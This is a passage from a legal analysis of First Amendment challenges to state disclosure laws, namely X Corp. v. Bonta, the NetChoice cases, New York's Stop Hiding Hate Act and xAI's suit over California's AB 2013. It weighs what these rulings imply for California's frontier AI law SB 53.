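4. Claims under the new statute follow favorable rulings. In the invented example, a ruling that raised *p* from 0.7 to 0.9 changed the decision. A first SB 53 claim soon after an appeals court upheld a similar disclosure law would fit that pattern, and a claim filed while the appeal was still open would count against it.

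## The Ninth Circuit's ruling on content-moderation reports: X Corp. v. Bonta

In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech, misinformation and other disputed kinds of content. X Corp., which runs the social network formerly called Twitter, had challenged the law that required these reports, Assembly Bill 587 (AB 587). Federal trial judges in California must follow the ruling, so a developer that challenges SB 53 there will almost certainly rely on it. The case also shows how California's attorney general responded when a company challenged a disclosure law he was responsible for enforcing.

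### What AB 587 required

California enacted AB 587 in September 2022 and exempted social media companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue. Judge Milan Smith, writing for the court in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), divided the law into a duty to post terms of service, a duty to report to the attorney general twice a year, and a penalty clause.

The posting duty required a company to publish its terms of service, the rules that users accept when they join, and to explain how users could flag a post and what the company might do about it.

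The report had to cover five categories of content: hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. The legislature later added the distribution of controlled substances. For each category, the company had to state whether its terms of service defined the category, provide any definition, and describe any policy meant to address that content. It also had to report how many posts in each category had been flagged, how many it had acted on, how often users had viewed and shared those posts before it acted, and how many users had appealed. It had to break these counts down further, for example by whether an employee, a user or software had flagged the post. Goldman calculated that the original version required at least 161 separate disclosures.

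The lawsuit left in place the parts of the report that did not name a category of content: the current terms of service, any changes since the last report, how automated systems enforced the rules, and how the company responded to users' complaints.

AB 587 did not require companies to remove content or adopt definitions. A company with no policy on extremism only had to report that it had none. But the attorney general had to publish every report in a searchable database, where anyone could compare the company's answer with its competitors'.

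A company that failed to post its terms, missed a reporting deadline or materially misstated what it reported faced a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day. In setting the amount, a court had to consider whether the company had made a reasonable, good-faith attempt to comply. The attorney general or a city attorney could sue, according to the bill summary on the legislative tracking site Plural Policy (2022).

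### The district court sides with California

X sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on September 8, 2023, before anyone could have broken the reporting duty. The first reports were not due until January 1, 2024, according to Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022). Besides its free-speech claim, X argued that AB 587 interfered with interstate commerce and conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects websites from liability for moderating what users post. It asked for a preliminary injunction on the speech and Section 230 claims.

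Judge William Shubb denied X Corp.'s motion for a preliminary injunction on December 28, 2023. He conceded that the reports did not fit easily within commercial speech, since they were not advertisements and companies had no particular economic motive to write them. He still applied *Zauderer*, the lenient test for factual commercial disclosures, because two other appeals courts had used it for disclosure rules in Texas and Florida content-moderation laws.

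Under that test, California won easily. Shubb considered the reports purely factual because a company only had to identify its existing policies. He also found them uncontroversial, reasoning that a controversial subject does not by itself make a report controversial. He considered the burden on speech acceptable because no company had to adopt any of the categories, and he found that the state had a substantial interest in helping people decide where to read and share news.

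X appealed in January 2024, but only over the report and the penalties attached to it, so the Ninth Circuit never considered the ruling on the duty to post terms of service.

California's lawyers defended the law on the same ground. In their *Answering Brief* (2024), Bonta, Patterson and colleagues described AB 587 as requiring companies to disclose facts about policies they had chosen themselves. They argued that *Zauderer* applied, that the law would pass the intermediate *Central Hudson* test even if *Zauderer* did not apply, and that strict scrutiny was the wrong standard. They did not argue that AB 587 could survive strict scrutiny if the court applied it. Seventeen other states and the District of Columbia supported California, including New York and Illinois, which now have their own frontier AI laws.

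### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

Judge Smith and two colleagues unanimously reversed Judge Shubb's decision on September 4, 2024. They ruled on the parts of the report tied to the listed categories, namely the definitions, policies and statistics.

The judges first had to decide whether X could bring a facial challenge, which would contest those parts for every company at once. The Supreme Court had decided *Moody v. NetChoice* two months earlier, after both sides had filed their main briefs, and Smith acknowledged that nobody in the case had paid much attention to the requirements for a facial challenge. He found it easy to compare AB 587's valid and invalid applications because the law required every company to answer the same questions. Each company would have to reveal its opinion on contentious matters such as what counts as hate speech, even if its answer was that it had no definition.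 Any First Amendment violation in requiring X to answer would therefore apply to the other companies too.

Smith's decisive holding was that the reports were not commercial speech, so neither *Zauderer* nor *Central Hudson* applied. The reports did not propose a transaction. The Ninth Circuit had sometimes treated statements that did not propose one as commercial, such as contract negotiations and warnings at the point of sale, but those told a customer something about the terms of a deal. In Smith's view, AB 587 went further by making a company express a view about its terms, including whether it believed that certain categories should be defined and prohibited. The reports were also not advertisements, and the companies had no economic motive for what they would write. California did not dispute the lack of economic motive on appeal.

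California's strongest argument was that AB 587 required platforms to report only on their existing policies. Smith accepted that a platform's terms of service and moderation policies might be commercial speech, but he concluded that the reports required companies to disclose their "opinions about and reasons for" those policies. He gave the example of whether a platform treats posts about election fraud as misinformation. He reasoned that writing a political belief into a policy does not make it commercial speech, because otherwise a state could demand almost any information from any business under a lenient test. He also rejected the argument that speech is commercial whenever customers might use it to choose a service. Some customers would like to know the political affiliations of a platform's managers, but a state could not compel that disclosure by calling it consumer information.

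Smith distinguished the Texas and Florida rules on the ground that they asked how platforms moderated in general, without singling out controversial subjects.

The court applied strict scrutiny because California did not contest that the law regulated speech by its content. The law failed that test because it was not narrowly tailored. Smith suggested that California could inform consumers by requiring a company to disclose whether it moderated certain categories, without defining them, or to release a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals. He added in a footnote that the court was not deciding whether those alternatives would be constitutional. Goldman welcomed the outcome but objected that a measure that may also be unconstitutional is a poor alternative.

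The opinion's strict-scrutiny analysis is a poor guide to how a better-defended law would fare, because California never argued that AB 587 could meet that standard. The state said its goal was to inform consumers. Preventing deaths would be a stronger interest, but a state would still have to show that no less restrictive rule would serve it.

In this preliminary ruling, the judges found that X was likely to succeed and that the other requirements for an injunction followed from that. They did not decide whether the parts of the report that named no category were constitutional. They told Shubb to block the category provisions and decide whether the rest of AB 587 could stand without them. The duty to post terms of service remained in force throughout.

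### The settlement

Shubb never had to decide that, because the two sides settled. They filed their agreement on February 24, 2025, and he entered it as a judgment on March 4. The California Legislature's *SB 251* (2025), an analysis of the bill that later funded the settlement, gives the terms. The judgment declared that the category provisions violated the First Amendment, both on their face and as applied to X, and permanently barred the attorney general from enforcing them. X permanently gave up its challenge to the rest of the law. California agreed to pay $345,576 in legal fees and costs, and the legislature set aside $359,813.73 to cover that amount with interest.

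The Ninth Circuit had said only that the provisions were likely unconstitutional. California then agreed to a judgment declaring them unconstitutional, and no court held a trial on AB 587.

The timing of the fee award is awkward for the state. On February 25, one day after the parties filed the settlement, the Supreme Court decided *Lackey v. Stinnie*, which ended fee awards based on a preliminary injunction alone. California had agreed to a permanent injunction, which still supports a fee award because the relief is lasting.

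By settling, California kept the remaining parts of the report requirement and avoided the risk of a second adverse opinion, which might have covered disclosures that mention no controversial subject. Other companies can still challenge those parts, since the settlement stops only X from doing so.

Assemblyman Jesse Gabriel, who wrote AB 587, said he was disappointed by the outcome but glad that important provisions remained in effect, according to the Washington Examiner's *California social media law that drew X ire is partially dismissed*.

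### Was the Ninth Circuit right?

The best argument for the result rests on platforms' editorial judgment rather than on the definition of commercial speech. A platform exercises editorial judgment when it decides which posts to remove, much as a newspaper does when it chooses which letters to print. The free-speech group FIRE, which filed a brief for X, makes this comparison in its summary of *X Corp. v. Bonta*. At oral argument, Judge Anthony Johnstone asked whether California could make the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s opinion page explain how it planned to address ideological balance, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *9th Circuit*. Few people would accept such a rule for a newspaper. The Reporters Committee had argued in its own brief that forcing publishers to disclose their editorial standards discourages them from publishing speech that the disclosure makes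 costlier or riskier.

Goldman thinks this pressure on editorial choices is the real problem with AB 587 and that the judges should have relied on it. When a state makes a platform publish its record on a subject, the platform has a reason to change how it handles that subject. The reports companies filed before the ruling give his argument some support. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism and hate, had sponsored the law. ADL's *AB587 Revisited* called X's report among the easiest to read but "at times the most bracing", partly because X disclosed that it had no definitions of extremism or radicalism. Such criticism pressures a company to adopt a definition, although AB 587 did not require one.

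Goldman also thinks the court's ground for the ruling is weak. Almost any corporate disclosure can affect whether customers use a product, so a later court could find an economic motive where Smith found none. He would have preferred the judges to ask, at least as a second basis for the ruling, whether the disclosures unduly burdened expression, a standard the Supreme Court had mentioned in *Moody*.

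A group of First Amendment and internet law scholars defended AB 587 in a brief written by a clinic at New York University. Two students who worked on the brief, Delaney and Liao, summarized its argument in *First Amendment and Internet Law Scholars Urge the Ninth Circuit to Protect ...*. The scholars argued that whether a company has a policy, and what that policy is, are facts about its service. Disclosing these facts, they argued, helps consumers choose among platforms, tells citizens how platforms affect public debate, and can alert users to dangers. Liao warned that a ruling against AB 587 could reach well beyond social media because much of the regulatory state rests on the same interests.

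California also responded to the newspaper comparison. Its lawyers pointed out that users must agree to a platform's moderation rules to use it, and that the platform reserves the right to act against people who break them. Newspaper readers do not agree to any such rules. Someone who can lose an account for "harassment" has an ordinary consumer interest in knowing what the company means by the word. This seems a strong argument for disclosing definitions that a platform already applies to its users.

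The ruling is weakest on the statistics. Reddit reported that about 45 million users had viewed posts involving harassment from the last quarter of 2023 before it removed them. Whether a post is harassment may be a matter of opinion, but once Reddit has applied its own label, the number of people who saw the post is a fact. Smith treated the statistics together with the definitions because both used the state's list of categories, and he gave little separate explanation of why a count expresses a view. But the list makes the company sort its decisions under politically loaded headings that the state chose, and a court worried about that could reasonably object to the numbers too.

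Companies and states will also disagree about how far the opinion extends. A narrow reading, limited to compelled opinions on disputed subjects, fits the opinion better than a broad one. Smith stressed that AB 587's categories were controversial, distinguished laws that did not name them, and left undecided the parts of the required report that covered moderation in general. At one point he also objected that AB 587 made companies "recast" their practices "in language prescribed by the State". Read broadly, that objection would cover many disclosure laws, since most specify what a company must address.

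### Did California ever enforce AB 587?

California does not appear to have ever sued a company under AB 587. It could have done so between January 1, 2024, when the first reports came due, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling that September. No injunction blocked enforcement during that period, and the only court to have considered the law had sided with the state.

There was also public evidence of possible violations. ADL reviewed the reports due in January and April 2024 and found that most companies had complied to some degree. Discord, LinkedIn, Reddit and Roblox had filed detailed reports. But Meta gave percentages instead of the raw number of times posts were viewed and shared before it acted on them, and TikTok did not directly report how many people had viewed the content it removed. YouTube maintained that the law did not cover it and that it was filing voluntarily. ADL concluded that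 platforms that left out views and shares could be violating the statute and estimated that the maximum fines had already reached almost $3 million per company.

The lack of enforcement against these companies is consistent with fear of losing the law on appeal, but it is weak evidence of that fear. A penalty case against Meta would have given a second large company a reason to attack the law while the Ninth Circuit was considering X's challenge. But an attorney general without that worry might also have held off. These were the first reports under a new law, most of the apparent violations concerned how companies presented their figures, and the statute required courts to take good-faith efforts into account. The office could also have asked companies privately to correct their reports. City attorneys could have sued too, and none seems to have done so.

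California had not enforced the law, and it argued in its appeal brief that X's Section 230 claim was premature because the company was only speculating that the state might take action against it. The privacy group EPIC (2024) likewise argued in a brief supporting California that X had asserted only hypothetical harm. These arguments did not save the category provisions, because the Ninth Circuit decided the case on free-speech grounds and never reached Section 230.

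After the settlement, a spokesperson for the attorney general told Courthouse News that the office was committed to enforcing California law, "including the remaining requirements of AB 587". In *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, Goldman doubted that the state was eager to enforce those requirements, because a suit would invite new constitutional challenges from the companies it targeted. He was predicting that First Amendment risk would discourage enforcement, and events so far have not contradicted him. But he also thought that the remaining provisions would benefit nobody, which would be reason enough for the state not to enforce them.

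Some companies have kept filing reports without any enforcement. Maynard's independent catalogue, *California AB 587 Terms-of-Service reports*, includes filings for the second half of 2025, after the settlement.

### New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the Stop Hiding Hate Act, in June 2024. The governor signed it that December, three months after the Ninth Circuit ruled against California. It requires social media companies to disclose how they monitor hate speech, extremism, harassment, disinformation and foreign political interference, the same five subjects that the original AB 587 covered.

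New York had also received a warning from a federal judge in Manhattan, who applied strict scrutiny in *Volokh v. James* (2023) and blocked the state's Hateful Conduct Law. That law requires social networks to publish a policy on hateful posts and give users a way to report them. The state's appeal was still pending when the governor signed the new act.

X sued New York's attorney general, Letitia James, in June 2025, the week the Stop Hiding Hate Act took effect. It called the act a "carbon copy" of AB 587, Fortune (2025) reported. The act's sponsors, Brad Hoylman-Sigal and Grace Lee, replied that X was using the First Amendment to avoid accountability. James asked the court to dismiss the suit. X responded in December that the two states' laws were identical in every way that mattered and that the Ninth Circuit had already found California's unconstitutional, according to MLex's *X Corp.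 defends legal challenge to New York content-moderation law* (2025).

Judge John Cronan dismissed the case on August 26, 2026. He rejected X's argument that the act exposed it to lawsuits and large fines unless it disclosed "highly sensitive and controversial speech", Reuters reported (Stempel, 2026). According to The Jerusalem Post, Cronan treated the reports as factual, uncontroversial information about X's service and found them reasonably related to New York's interest in helping people make informed choices about social media. This is *Zauderer* review, and Shubb had ruled in essentially the same way in California before the Ninth Circuit reversed him. *Court Says X Must Disclose Its Content Moderation Policies* (2026), from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, also quotes Cronan as writing that speech does not stop being commercial "merely because it alludes to a matter of public debate".

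The Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind Cronan. The Second Circuit's do, and that court has long applied *Zauderer* to disclosures that do not correct deception. In 2009, for example, it upheld New York City's rule requiring chain restaurants to post calorie counts. That precedent did not settle X's case, because calories are a much less political subject than hate speech, but it gave New York a better starting point than California had.

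The Hateful Conduct Law has also fared better recently. The Second Circuit asked New York's highest court how to interpret it, and in 2026 a divided court chose a narrow reading that will probably save it, according to *In 'Volokh v. James', a Narrow Reading Saves New York's Hateful Conduct Law* (Mann and Polster, 2026). A state's highest court has the final word on what the state's statutes mean, so it generally has more freedom than federal judges to save a law by reading it narrowly.

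New York's experience suggests that one state's defeat does not necessarily stop another from adopting and defending the same kind of law. It is weaker evidence about whether a defeat deters enforcement, because James had to respond once X sued, whereas an attorney general who brings a first penalty case chooses to put the law at risk. Cronan's ruling does not bind other courts. If the Second Circuit adopted his reasoning, it and the Ninth Circuit would have reached opposite results on nearly identical laws, and the Supreme Court often takes cases to resolve that kind of conflict.

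## The NetChoice suits and the rule against forced risk opinions

Nineteen days before it ruled for X, the Ninth Circuit blocked another California reporting requirement in a suit brought by NetChoice, a trade association that challenges state technology laws across the country. The requirement, part of the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, made online businesses assess how their products might harm children and give those assessments to the attorney general on request. SB 53 also makes companies write about risk, so an AI developer might find this ruling even more useful than the one X won.

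### How NetChoice sues

NetChoice has dozens of members, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Netflix and X, according to Reuters (2026). It set up a litigation center in March 2023, Pluribus News reported. By September 2024, it had filed ten suits against new state laws, mostly about social media and children, and won temporary injunctions in nine, according to LexisNexis' *NetChoice’s Leadership of Tech’s Legal Fights with States* (2024).

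NetChoice usually sues before a law takes effect. It challenged the Design Code in December 2022, a year and a half before the law was due to start, so California's attorney general never had the chance to choose a first defendant. Suing through an association also helps the companies because none of them has to be the named opponent of a child-safety law. An injunction limited to the plaintiff, which *Trump v. CASA* now generally requires, can still cover every member.

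NetChoice does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier AI laws. It could sue on behalf of members such as Google and Meta, which train large AI models.

### What the Design Code made companies write

California's legislature passed the Design Code unanimously in 2022. The law covers businesses whose online services people under 18 are likely to use. It required them to write a Data Protection Impact Assessment for each such service, identifying any risk of "material detriment to children" from how they managed data.

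The statute listed eight questions for the report. Six concerned harm, such as whether the product's design could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content, or whether its algorithms or targeted advertising could hurt them. The other two were whether the product had features meant to keep people using it longer, and whether and why it collected children's sensitive personal information. The business then had to make a plan, with a timetable, to reduce or eliminate each risk before children used the service.

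The reports stayed confidential even after the attorney general obtained them. Only the attorney general could sue, seeking up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. A business that had substantially complied with the reporting duties was entitled to written notice and 90 days to fix any violation before being sued.

Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the whole law in September 2023. She assumed that only the intermediate *Central Hudson* test applied and found that the challenged provisions would probably fail even that. California appealed with the support of the District of Columbia and 20 states, including New York and Illinois.

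### Why the Ninth Circuit saw a forced opinion

The same three judges decided this appeal and X's case, and Judge Milan Smith wrote both opinions. In August 2024, the panel concluded in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024) that the risk reports probably violated the First Amendment.

California had argued that the reports concerned data management and did not require a company to judge content. Smith replied that a company cannot estimate a child's chance of seeing harmful material without first deciding what is harmful. He used the state's own example of a student who researches eating disorders for school and then sees more posts about them because the site has profiled her. The company must decide what kind of content about eating disorders harms children before it can say whether those posts are a risk. The law then required it to mitigate the risk, which in Smith's view made the company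 a censor acting for the state.

California also stressed that the public would never see the reports. Smith answered that the First Amendment can apply even when a company has to speak only to the government, citing a 2021 Supreme Court decision on charities' donor lists. His answer weakens an obvious defense of SB 53's confidential filings. Smith accepted that confidentiality might make a reporting duty less burdensome, but added that it also made the reports less useful for informing the public.

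He then found that the reports were not commercial speech. They were not advertisements, they made companies comment on controversial public issues as well as their own products, and the companies had no clear economic motive for writing them. Strict scrutiny therefore applied, and California probably could not meet it because the state could instead have encouraged companies to offer voluntary content filters, taught families to use them, or relied on existing criminal law.

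Smith's opinion may still allow some mandatory risk reports. A group supporting California had warned that a ruling against the state would endanger privacy assessments under other laws, including the state's main privacy statute. Smith said that statute's rules were different because they require large businesses to report facts, such as how many customers have asked them to delete data. He added that making businesses measure and disclose to the government "certain types of risks" from their services "might not create a problem". He objected to the Design Code because it required businesses to report on the risk of children encountering disfavored speech. He left open whether a shorter report, limited to the questions about product features and data collection, would survive a First Amendment challenge.

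On this reading, a state cannot make companies give opinions about which speech is harmful, but it may be able to make them assess other dangers. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly connect the ruling to concerns about censorship and editorial judgment over other people's speech. A developer challenging SB 53 would prefer a broader reading and could quote Smith's complaint about "highly subjective opinions", which describes many predictions about catastrophic risk. The narrower reading fits the opinion better, because Smith returned to censorship at nearly every step. But his remark about other risks was tentative and unnecessary to the decision, so later judges need not follow it. The remark also concerned reports to the government, whereas SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks.

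### The second injunction and the 2026 ruling

The August 2024 decision kept the injunction against the reports and the mitigation plans. It also kept the injunction against the 90-day period for fixing violations, because the wording of that provision depended on the reports. The judges lifted the rest of the injunction and returned the case to Freeman, who had not considered how the other provisions would apply to all the businesses they covered. One of those provisions also compelled speech, by requiring businesses to present their privacy policies and terms in language children could understand. Smith thought much of this speech was likely to be factual and uncontroversial.

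NetChoice asked for a new injunction, and California agreed to a temporary stay of enforcement, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Attorney General Bonta may have agreed out of caution, or he may have wanted to avoid an argument about interim relief that he would probably lose, since Freeman had already blocked the whole law once.

Freeman blocked the whole law again in March 2025, accepting a new theory from NetChoice. The Design Code applies to services "likely to be accessed by children", and NetChoice argued that a company would have to examine its content to find out whether the law covered its service. If so, every duty in the law depended on content and had to survive strict scrutiny.

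The Ninth Circuit undid most of that order on March 12, 2026, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*. Smith, writing again for the same three judges, wrote that the law also covers a company if many of its users are children, which the company can learn from audience data. A ride-hailing or payment app might therefore be covered without publishing anything aimed at children. NetChoice had not shown how the law would affect such businesses, and Smith said that a group with its experience presumably knew what a facial challenge required.

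The judges kept the injunction against two sets of rules because they were vague, not because they compelled speech. One limited how companies used children's data, and the other banned "dark patterns", interface designs that manipulate users' choices. Both relied on terms such as "materially detrimental" to a child's "well-being", which could cover anything from financial exploitation to lost sleep or hurt feelings. SB 53 is less open to a vagueness challenge because it defines catastrophic risk partly by numbers of casualties and dollars of damage.

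The ruling took effect on April 3, 2026. According to *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (Pozza, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), businesses must now either estimate users' ages or give everyone the privacy protections meant for children. They must also set strong privacy defaults and limit their collection of children's precise locations. The duty to write risk reports remains blocked, and California did not try to revive it in the second appeal.

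### The addictive-feeds law

California did better in another case, also called *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), about the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, or SB 976. That law restricts feeds that use a minor's personal data to select posts, unless a parent consents. The Ninth Circuit left those restrictions in force in September 2025. It held that NetChoice could not bring its members' individual claims without their participation, because whether a feed expresses a platform's own message depends on how its algorithm works.

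NetChoice won on a smaller point, the law's requirement that minors' accounts hide the number of likes and shares on posts by default. The judges found that this requirement regulated content and was not the least restrictive way to protect minors' mental health. They later declined to rehear the case. By August 2026 a federal judge had again refused to block the feed restrictions, this time for Meta, Google and TikTok, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*.

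In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, Ariel Fox Johnson (2026), a lawyer who filed a brief supporting the Design Code, thinks the Ninth Circuit has largely rejected NetChoice's attacks on the two laws. She is right about most of the rules on design and privacy, but California has had much less success with reporting duties. SB 976 originally required platforms to publish how many minors used them each year and how many had a parent's consent for certain features. Judge Edward Davila blocked that requirement on December 31, 2024, but not the feed restrictions. He saw no reason to think that publishing the numbers would reduce minors' use of social media, and California does not appear to have appealed that part of his order.

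Davila's order should worry a state that relies on the difference between facts and opinions. The number of minors on a platform is a fact, and a company can publish it without judging anyone's speech. California still lost because it could not show what publishing the number would achieve.

### Texas, Florida and *Moody*

Two other appeals courts had been more willing to uphold disclosure duties. In 2021, Texas and Florida passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove posts or ban users. The laws also required disclosures. NetChoice and another trade group, CCIA, challenged both laws.

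Texas required platforms to publish their content rules, describe how they moderated and promoted posts, and report twice a year how many posts they had acted against. Platforms also had to tell users why they had removed a post and allow an appeal. A federal judge blocked the law in December 2021, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton*. The Fifth Circuit reversed in September 2022 and upheld all the disclosure duties under *Zauderer*. The platforms had complained about the work involved, but the judges considered only whether the duties would discourage protected speech, and found that the platforms had not shown they would.

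In May 2022, the Eleventh Circuit, also applying *Zauderer*, had allowed Florida to make platforms publish their standards, tell users about rule changes and give users view counts for their posts on request. But it blocked a duty to give users a "thorough rationale" each time a platform removed a post. The judges thought this duty would discourage platforms from moderating at all, because YouTube had removed more than a billion comments in a single quarter and a platform could owe up to $100,000 in damages on each claim.

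These decisions differ from Smith's partly because the laws they reviewed covered facts a platform already knows or can count, such as its own rules and the number of posts it removes. The Design Code required a company to predict harm and decide which speech would cause it. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits were also more willing than Smith to apply *Zauderer* to speech outside advertising, so they might have treated a borderline risk report more leniently.

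Neither decision is binding today. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court vacated both judgments. It did not review the general disclosure duties because it had agreed to consider only the limits on content moderation and the duty to explain individual removals. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a court must identify everything a law covers before weighing its unconstitutional applications against the rest. The lower courts had not considered whether the laws also covered direct messages, Gmail's filtering or customer reviews on Etsy.

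Kagan told the lower courts to ask whether the duty to explain removals unduly burdened expression on each kind of service it covered. Justice Samuel Alito noted in a separate opinion that NetChoice did not dispute that many platforms already notified users of removals and let them appeal. A state could make a similar argument about AI developers that published safety frameworks before any law required them.

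*Moody* makes a facial challenge much harder when a law affects different businesses in different ways, which is why NetChoice lost on the Design Code's coverage in 2026. But six weeks after *Moody*, the Ninth Circuit blocked the Code's requirement to write risk reports, because it raised the same First Amendment problem for every covered business. Each had to consider whether children might encounter harmful material, even if it concluded that they would not. SB 53 likewise requires every large developer to address the same ten topics in its framework, so California should not expect *Moody* to protect that requirement.

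The case can still take years after such a ruling. In June 2026, the federal judge who had first blocked Florida's law five years earlier declined to rule for either side without a trial, according to Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt.

### NetChoice's record since 2024

NetChoice has continued to win in trial courts but has done worse on appeal. NetChoice (2025) counted ten new suits and four permanent injunctions that year. Three of the injunctions blocked limits on minors' access to social media, in Arkansas, Ohio and Louisiana. The fourth blocked a Maryland rule that stopped companies from telling customers that a new tax had raised prices.

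In 2026 NetChoice won further injunctions against Virginia's limits on minors' use of social media (Bissell, *Court Hits Pause on Virginia’s Social Media Restrictions for Minors*) and a second Arkansas age-verification law (Law360, *NetChoice v. Griffin et al*). In June a judge blocked Nebraska's age checks but let the state require a dashboard for parents to monitor their children's accounts (MediaPost, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, 2026).

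Appeals courts have been more favorable to the states. The Sixth Circuit threw out the Ohio injunction on June 18, 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Children’s Privacy Mid-Year Update* (2026). It later put that ruling on hold while NetChoice sought Supreme Court review. The Eleventh Circuit allowed Florida to enforce its limits on children's accounts, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*. In October it rejected NetChoice's challenge to Georgia's law, as reported in Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law Restricting Under-16-Year-Old Social Media* (2026). The Fifth Circuit let Mississippi's age-verification law take effect in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene, even though Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the law was probably unconstitutional.

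NetChoice's *Litigation Center* lists two appeals decided in its favor, against an age-verification law in Tennessee and a content restriction in Texas. Counting California's feed restrictions, states have fared better than NetChoice in five of these seven appeals since the start of 2025.

All seven appeals concerned what minors could see or whether they could use a service. SB 53 does not restrict anyone's access to an AI model, so those decisions are a poor guide to whether it would survive a challenge. The warning-label cases are somewhat closer, because those laws make companies speak. A federal judge blocked Colorado's label law in November 2025, according to Beecher Local's *NetChoice scores legal win in social media warning lawsuit* (2025). NetChoice is also fighting labels in Minnesota and California, and on November 13, 2026 it sued New York over warnings that Foster (2026) called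 "state-scripted" in *NetChoice Sues New York*. SB 53 differs from the label laws in letting each developer write its own framework instead of dictating the message.

The most useful comparisons are the few rulings on company reports and published policies. In 2022, Texas won its case and Florida won most of its own. New York won an initial ruling against X in 2026. California lost three times in 2024, over risks to children, categories of disputed content and the number of minors on each platform. An attorney general in California therefore had more reason than one in New York to worry about a reporting law.

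### What the states did after losing

States generally kept defending their laws. California appealed both Design Code injunctions and recovered most of the statute, while Florida, Georgia and Ohio won on appeal after losing at trial. But California fought harder for its rules on design and data than for its reporting duties. It settled with X, left the risk reports out of its second Design Code appeal and apparently accepted Davila's order on the number of minors. This suggests that Bonta's office took seriously the danger of another bad precedent on compelled speech. It is weaker evidence of how the office approaches enforcement, because ceasing to defend a duty that a court has blocked is different from choosing not to enforce one that is still in effect.

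Legislatures often tried again with different wording. Arkansas passed its second age-verification law after a court struck down the first. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* points out that design codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina avoid the terms that the Ninth Circuit found too vague, and that California could remove them too. But new wording does not prevent lawsuits. South Carolina's code faced a challenge as soon as the governor signed it in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Where We Stand Social Media Access Laws*. Dickerson's *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (2026) reports that NetChoice sued Vermont in November.

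California does not appear to have brought a penalty case under the parts of the Design Code that took effect in April 2026. The state could still be preparing cases, since eight months is a short time to investigate a company under a new law, or it could be acting cautiously while NetChoice's challenge is pending.

Florida's attorney general, by contrast, sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in April 2025 under the state's new limits on children's accounts, while NetChoice's challenge to that law was still pending. He added claims under Florida's older statute on deceptive and unfair trade practices, so the case did not depend entirely on the new law. A federal judge blocked the new law that June, but the Eleventh Circuit later sided with Florida. The risk of losing in court did not stop him from filing, though he was enforcing a restriction on access rather than a duty to publish.

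## xAI's challenge to California's training-data disclosure law

*xAI v. Bonta* is the pending case that matters most for the frontier AI laws. Elon Musk's AI company wants the Ninth Circuit to block Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which makes AI developers publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. AB 2013 covers the same companies and products as SB 53, unlike the laws on social media and children that X and NetChoice fought. The court heard the appeal on November 18, 2026 and had published no decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The company now calls itself SpaceXAI but is litigating under its old name.

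### What AB 2013 requires

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and the first training-data summaries were due on January 1, 2026. The law covers anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system (one that produces text, images or other content) and makes it available to Californians, even for free. It has no revenue threshold, so a start-up has the same duty as OpenAI. It applies to systems released since January 1, 2022, and developers must post a summary before releasing a substantial update, such as a retrained version. Systems used only for security and integrity or to operate aircraft are exempt, as are defense and national security systems available only to federal bodies.

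The summary goes on the developer's own website and must address at least twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces from the trial court's order:

1. where the datasets came from or who owns them
2. how they serve the system's intended purpose
3. roughly how many data points they contain
4. what types of data points those are
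5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate information about consumers
9. whether the developer cleaned or otherwise processed the data, and why
10. the period of collection, and whether it is continuing
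11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, which a computer generates

Most of the required disclosures are facts a developer could look up, such as a date, a rough count or a yes or no. For two, the developer must explain how the data serves the system's purpose and why it processed the data. The statute requires a "high-level summary" but doesn't specify how detailed it must be. As of January 2026, the attorney general had issued no guidance on that point, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026). The statute also has no exception for trade secrets, whereas SB 53 lets developers redact them.

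AB 2013 has no penalty clause either. According to Popular AI, a legislative committee identified the Unfair Competition Law as the likely way to enforce it, and the state's Justice Department requested money from that law's fund to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty. Suing under the older law would not avoid the constitutional challenge here, because a claim that a missing summary is "unlawful" would still put AB 2013's validity before the court.

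### The complaint and the request for an injunction

xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on December 29, 2025. It asked a federal court in California to declare AB 2013 unconstitutional and permanently stop him from enforcing it, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The complaint was mainly about trade secrets. xAI described its training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported.

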